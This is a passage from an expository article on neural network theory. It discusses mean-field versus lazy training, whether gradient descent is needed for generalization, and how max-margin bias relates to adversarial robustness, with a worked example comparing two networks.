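Between 1 and 15 of the 2,048 directions account for most of the networks' accuracy. The second image in each mixed input had little influence. The mean-field networks' predictions matched its label on 49.5% of these inputs for two-class Imagenette and 9.3% for the ten-class version, about the same as guessing.

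But this isn't strong evidence for the variation norm in particular, because lazy networks behaved similarly. Morwani and colleagues also prove a version of their theorem for the tangent kernel, on a more specialized dataset. A linear classifier for two classes also relies on exactly one direction. So the result may mainly mean that ResNet-50 features are easy to separate linearly and that both kinds of network rely on this.

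The hidden weights distinguish the two kinds of training better. Under mean-field scaling, the effective rank of the hidden weight matrix (roughly, the number of directions it uses) dropped sharply during training. Under lazy training it stayed high, and Morwani and colleagues had to search for the important directions by solving a separate optimization problem. One would expect this difference if neurons turn towards a few useful directions only when they can move far. Morwani and colleagues didn't measure margins, so the experiment doesn't show how close either network came to its max-margin solution.

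They also removed the important directions from the data and trained a second network on the rest. It also reached high accuracy, so the first network had ignored useful information. On two-class Imagenette, when two networks were trained independently on the full features, about 96% of the more accurate network's mistakes were also made by the other. This overlap fell to 79% between the first network and the one trained on the remaining directions. Averaging the outputs of these two networks also made predictions more robust to random noise in the features than averaging two networks trained on the full features.

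### Replacing gradient descent

Even if networks with larger margins made fewer errors, the correlation wouldn't show that the margin was the cause. Width, learning rate and training time all affect the margin, but they also affect other properties of the network. Another approach is to keep the architecture and data fixed and replace the training algorithm.

The most extreme replacement for gradient descent is guess and check, which draws random weights until a draw fits the training data. If the resulting networks predicted as well as trained ones, gradient descent's preference for large margins would not be needed to explain generalization. Experiments have given conflicting results. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chiang and colleagues found guess and check about as good as gradient descent, and better in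 wider networks. Peleg and Hein then pointed out confounding factors in that experiment. In their tests, guess and check did worse than gradient descent, especially in wide networks, and only gradient descent benefited from extra width.

Alexander and colleagues settled the question for one simple model, recovering a low-rank matrix from a limited number of measurements. The model represents the matrix as a product of weight matrices, optionally with a nonlinear function between them. They proved that if this function is antisymmetric, like tanh, guess and check gets worse as the width grows. In the limit of infinite width, it does no better than a single random draw that ignores the training data.

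With two layers, each entry of the product is a sum over all hidden neurons. If the function is antisymmetric and the weights are independent and symmetric, different entries are uncorrelated. With many neurons, the entries also become nearly Gaussian and therefore nearly independent, so knowing that some of them fit the data gives almost no information about the others. Gradient descent from small weights, by contrast, tends to find low-rank matrices, and it recovered the matrix well at every width tested.

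Increasing depth instead of width reverses the result. For linear networks with suitably normalized random weights, guess and check becomes perfect as the number of layers grows. So in this model, gradient descent is essential for wide, shallow networks but not for very deep ones.

This supports the view that training matters in wide two-layer networks, but it doesn't show that the margin is the reason. The model uses the squared loss, under which no margin grows, and the theorem about width excludes the ReLU because the ReLU isn't antisymmetric. An analogous test for classification would compare networks that all fit the training data and are as similar as possible except in their variation-norm margins.

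### Large margins and small changes to the input

A large margin might also protect a network against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly to flip the prediction. In a fully connected ReLU network, unlike in a linear classifier, the margin divided by the layer norms is only a lower bound on the distance from the nearest training example to the boundary.

Lyu and Li measured the actual distances for the five stages of their MNIST network, using a standard attack that searches for the smallest change that flips a prediction. On test images, the five stages were almost equally robust to changes shorter than about 0.2, on a scale where each pixel lies between 0 and 1. For longer changes, robustness improved steadily up to epoch 935, and the final network was always clearly more robust than the first. But the gain was much smaller than the 21-fold increase in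 the margin. Lyu and Li suggest that the network's sensitivity to its input also changed during training.

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, prove that max-margin training can produce networks that are accurate but fragile. The data are $d$-dimensional and come from $k$ Gaussian clusters, each with its own label. The cluster centres have length $\sqrt d$ and are nearly orthogonal. If the number of examples is at least proportional to $k$, up to logarithmic factors, with high probability every KKT point of the margin problem in weight space has a small test error, whatever the width. This result covers every two-layer ReLU network that gradient flow reaches after fitting the data, so it does not depend on whether training finds the best KKT point.

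The same KKT points are all vulnerable to input changes much shorter than $\sqrt d$, although some networks withstand changes of order $\sqrt d$. The harmful change depends only on the data distribution, so an attacker can use it without knowing the network's weights.

A simplified case shows why a larger margin can go with less robustness. It has 10,000 inputs and 100 clusters, half of them positive. Each cluster is a single point at a distance of 100 from the origin, and the points are all at right angles to one another. The table compares two networks that both output exactly $+1$ or $-1$ on every cluster.

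| Network | Neurons | Normalized margin | Shortest change that flips a prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron for each class, pointing at the sum of that class's centres | 2 | 3.5 | about 10 |
| One neuron for each cluster, with an offset that keeps it off at all the others | 100 | 0.005 | about 71 |

The first network's margin, measured in the variation norm of its neurons, is about 700 times as large as the second's because two shared neurons need far less weight than 100 separate ones. But sharing also makes the network easy to fool, because the effects of moving an input slightly away from every positive centre and slightly towards every negative one add up across all 100 clusters. The second network avoids this because its neurons don't respond to small contributions from other clusters.

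Frei and colleagues chose well-separated clusters because no classifier can be robust if examples with opposite labels lie close together. Their result is compatible with the MNIST experiment, in which longer training made a network more robust than it had been earlier. That experiment didn't compare the network with the most robust one that could fit the same data.
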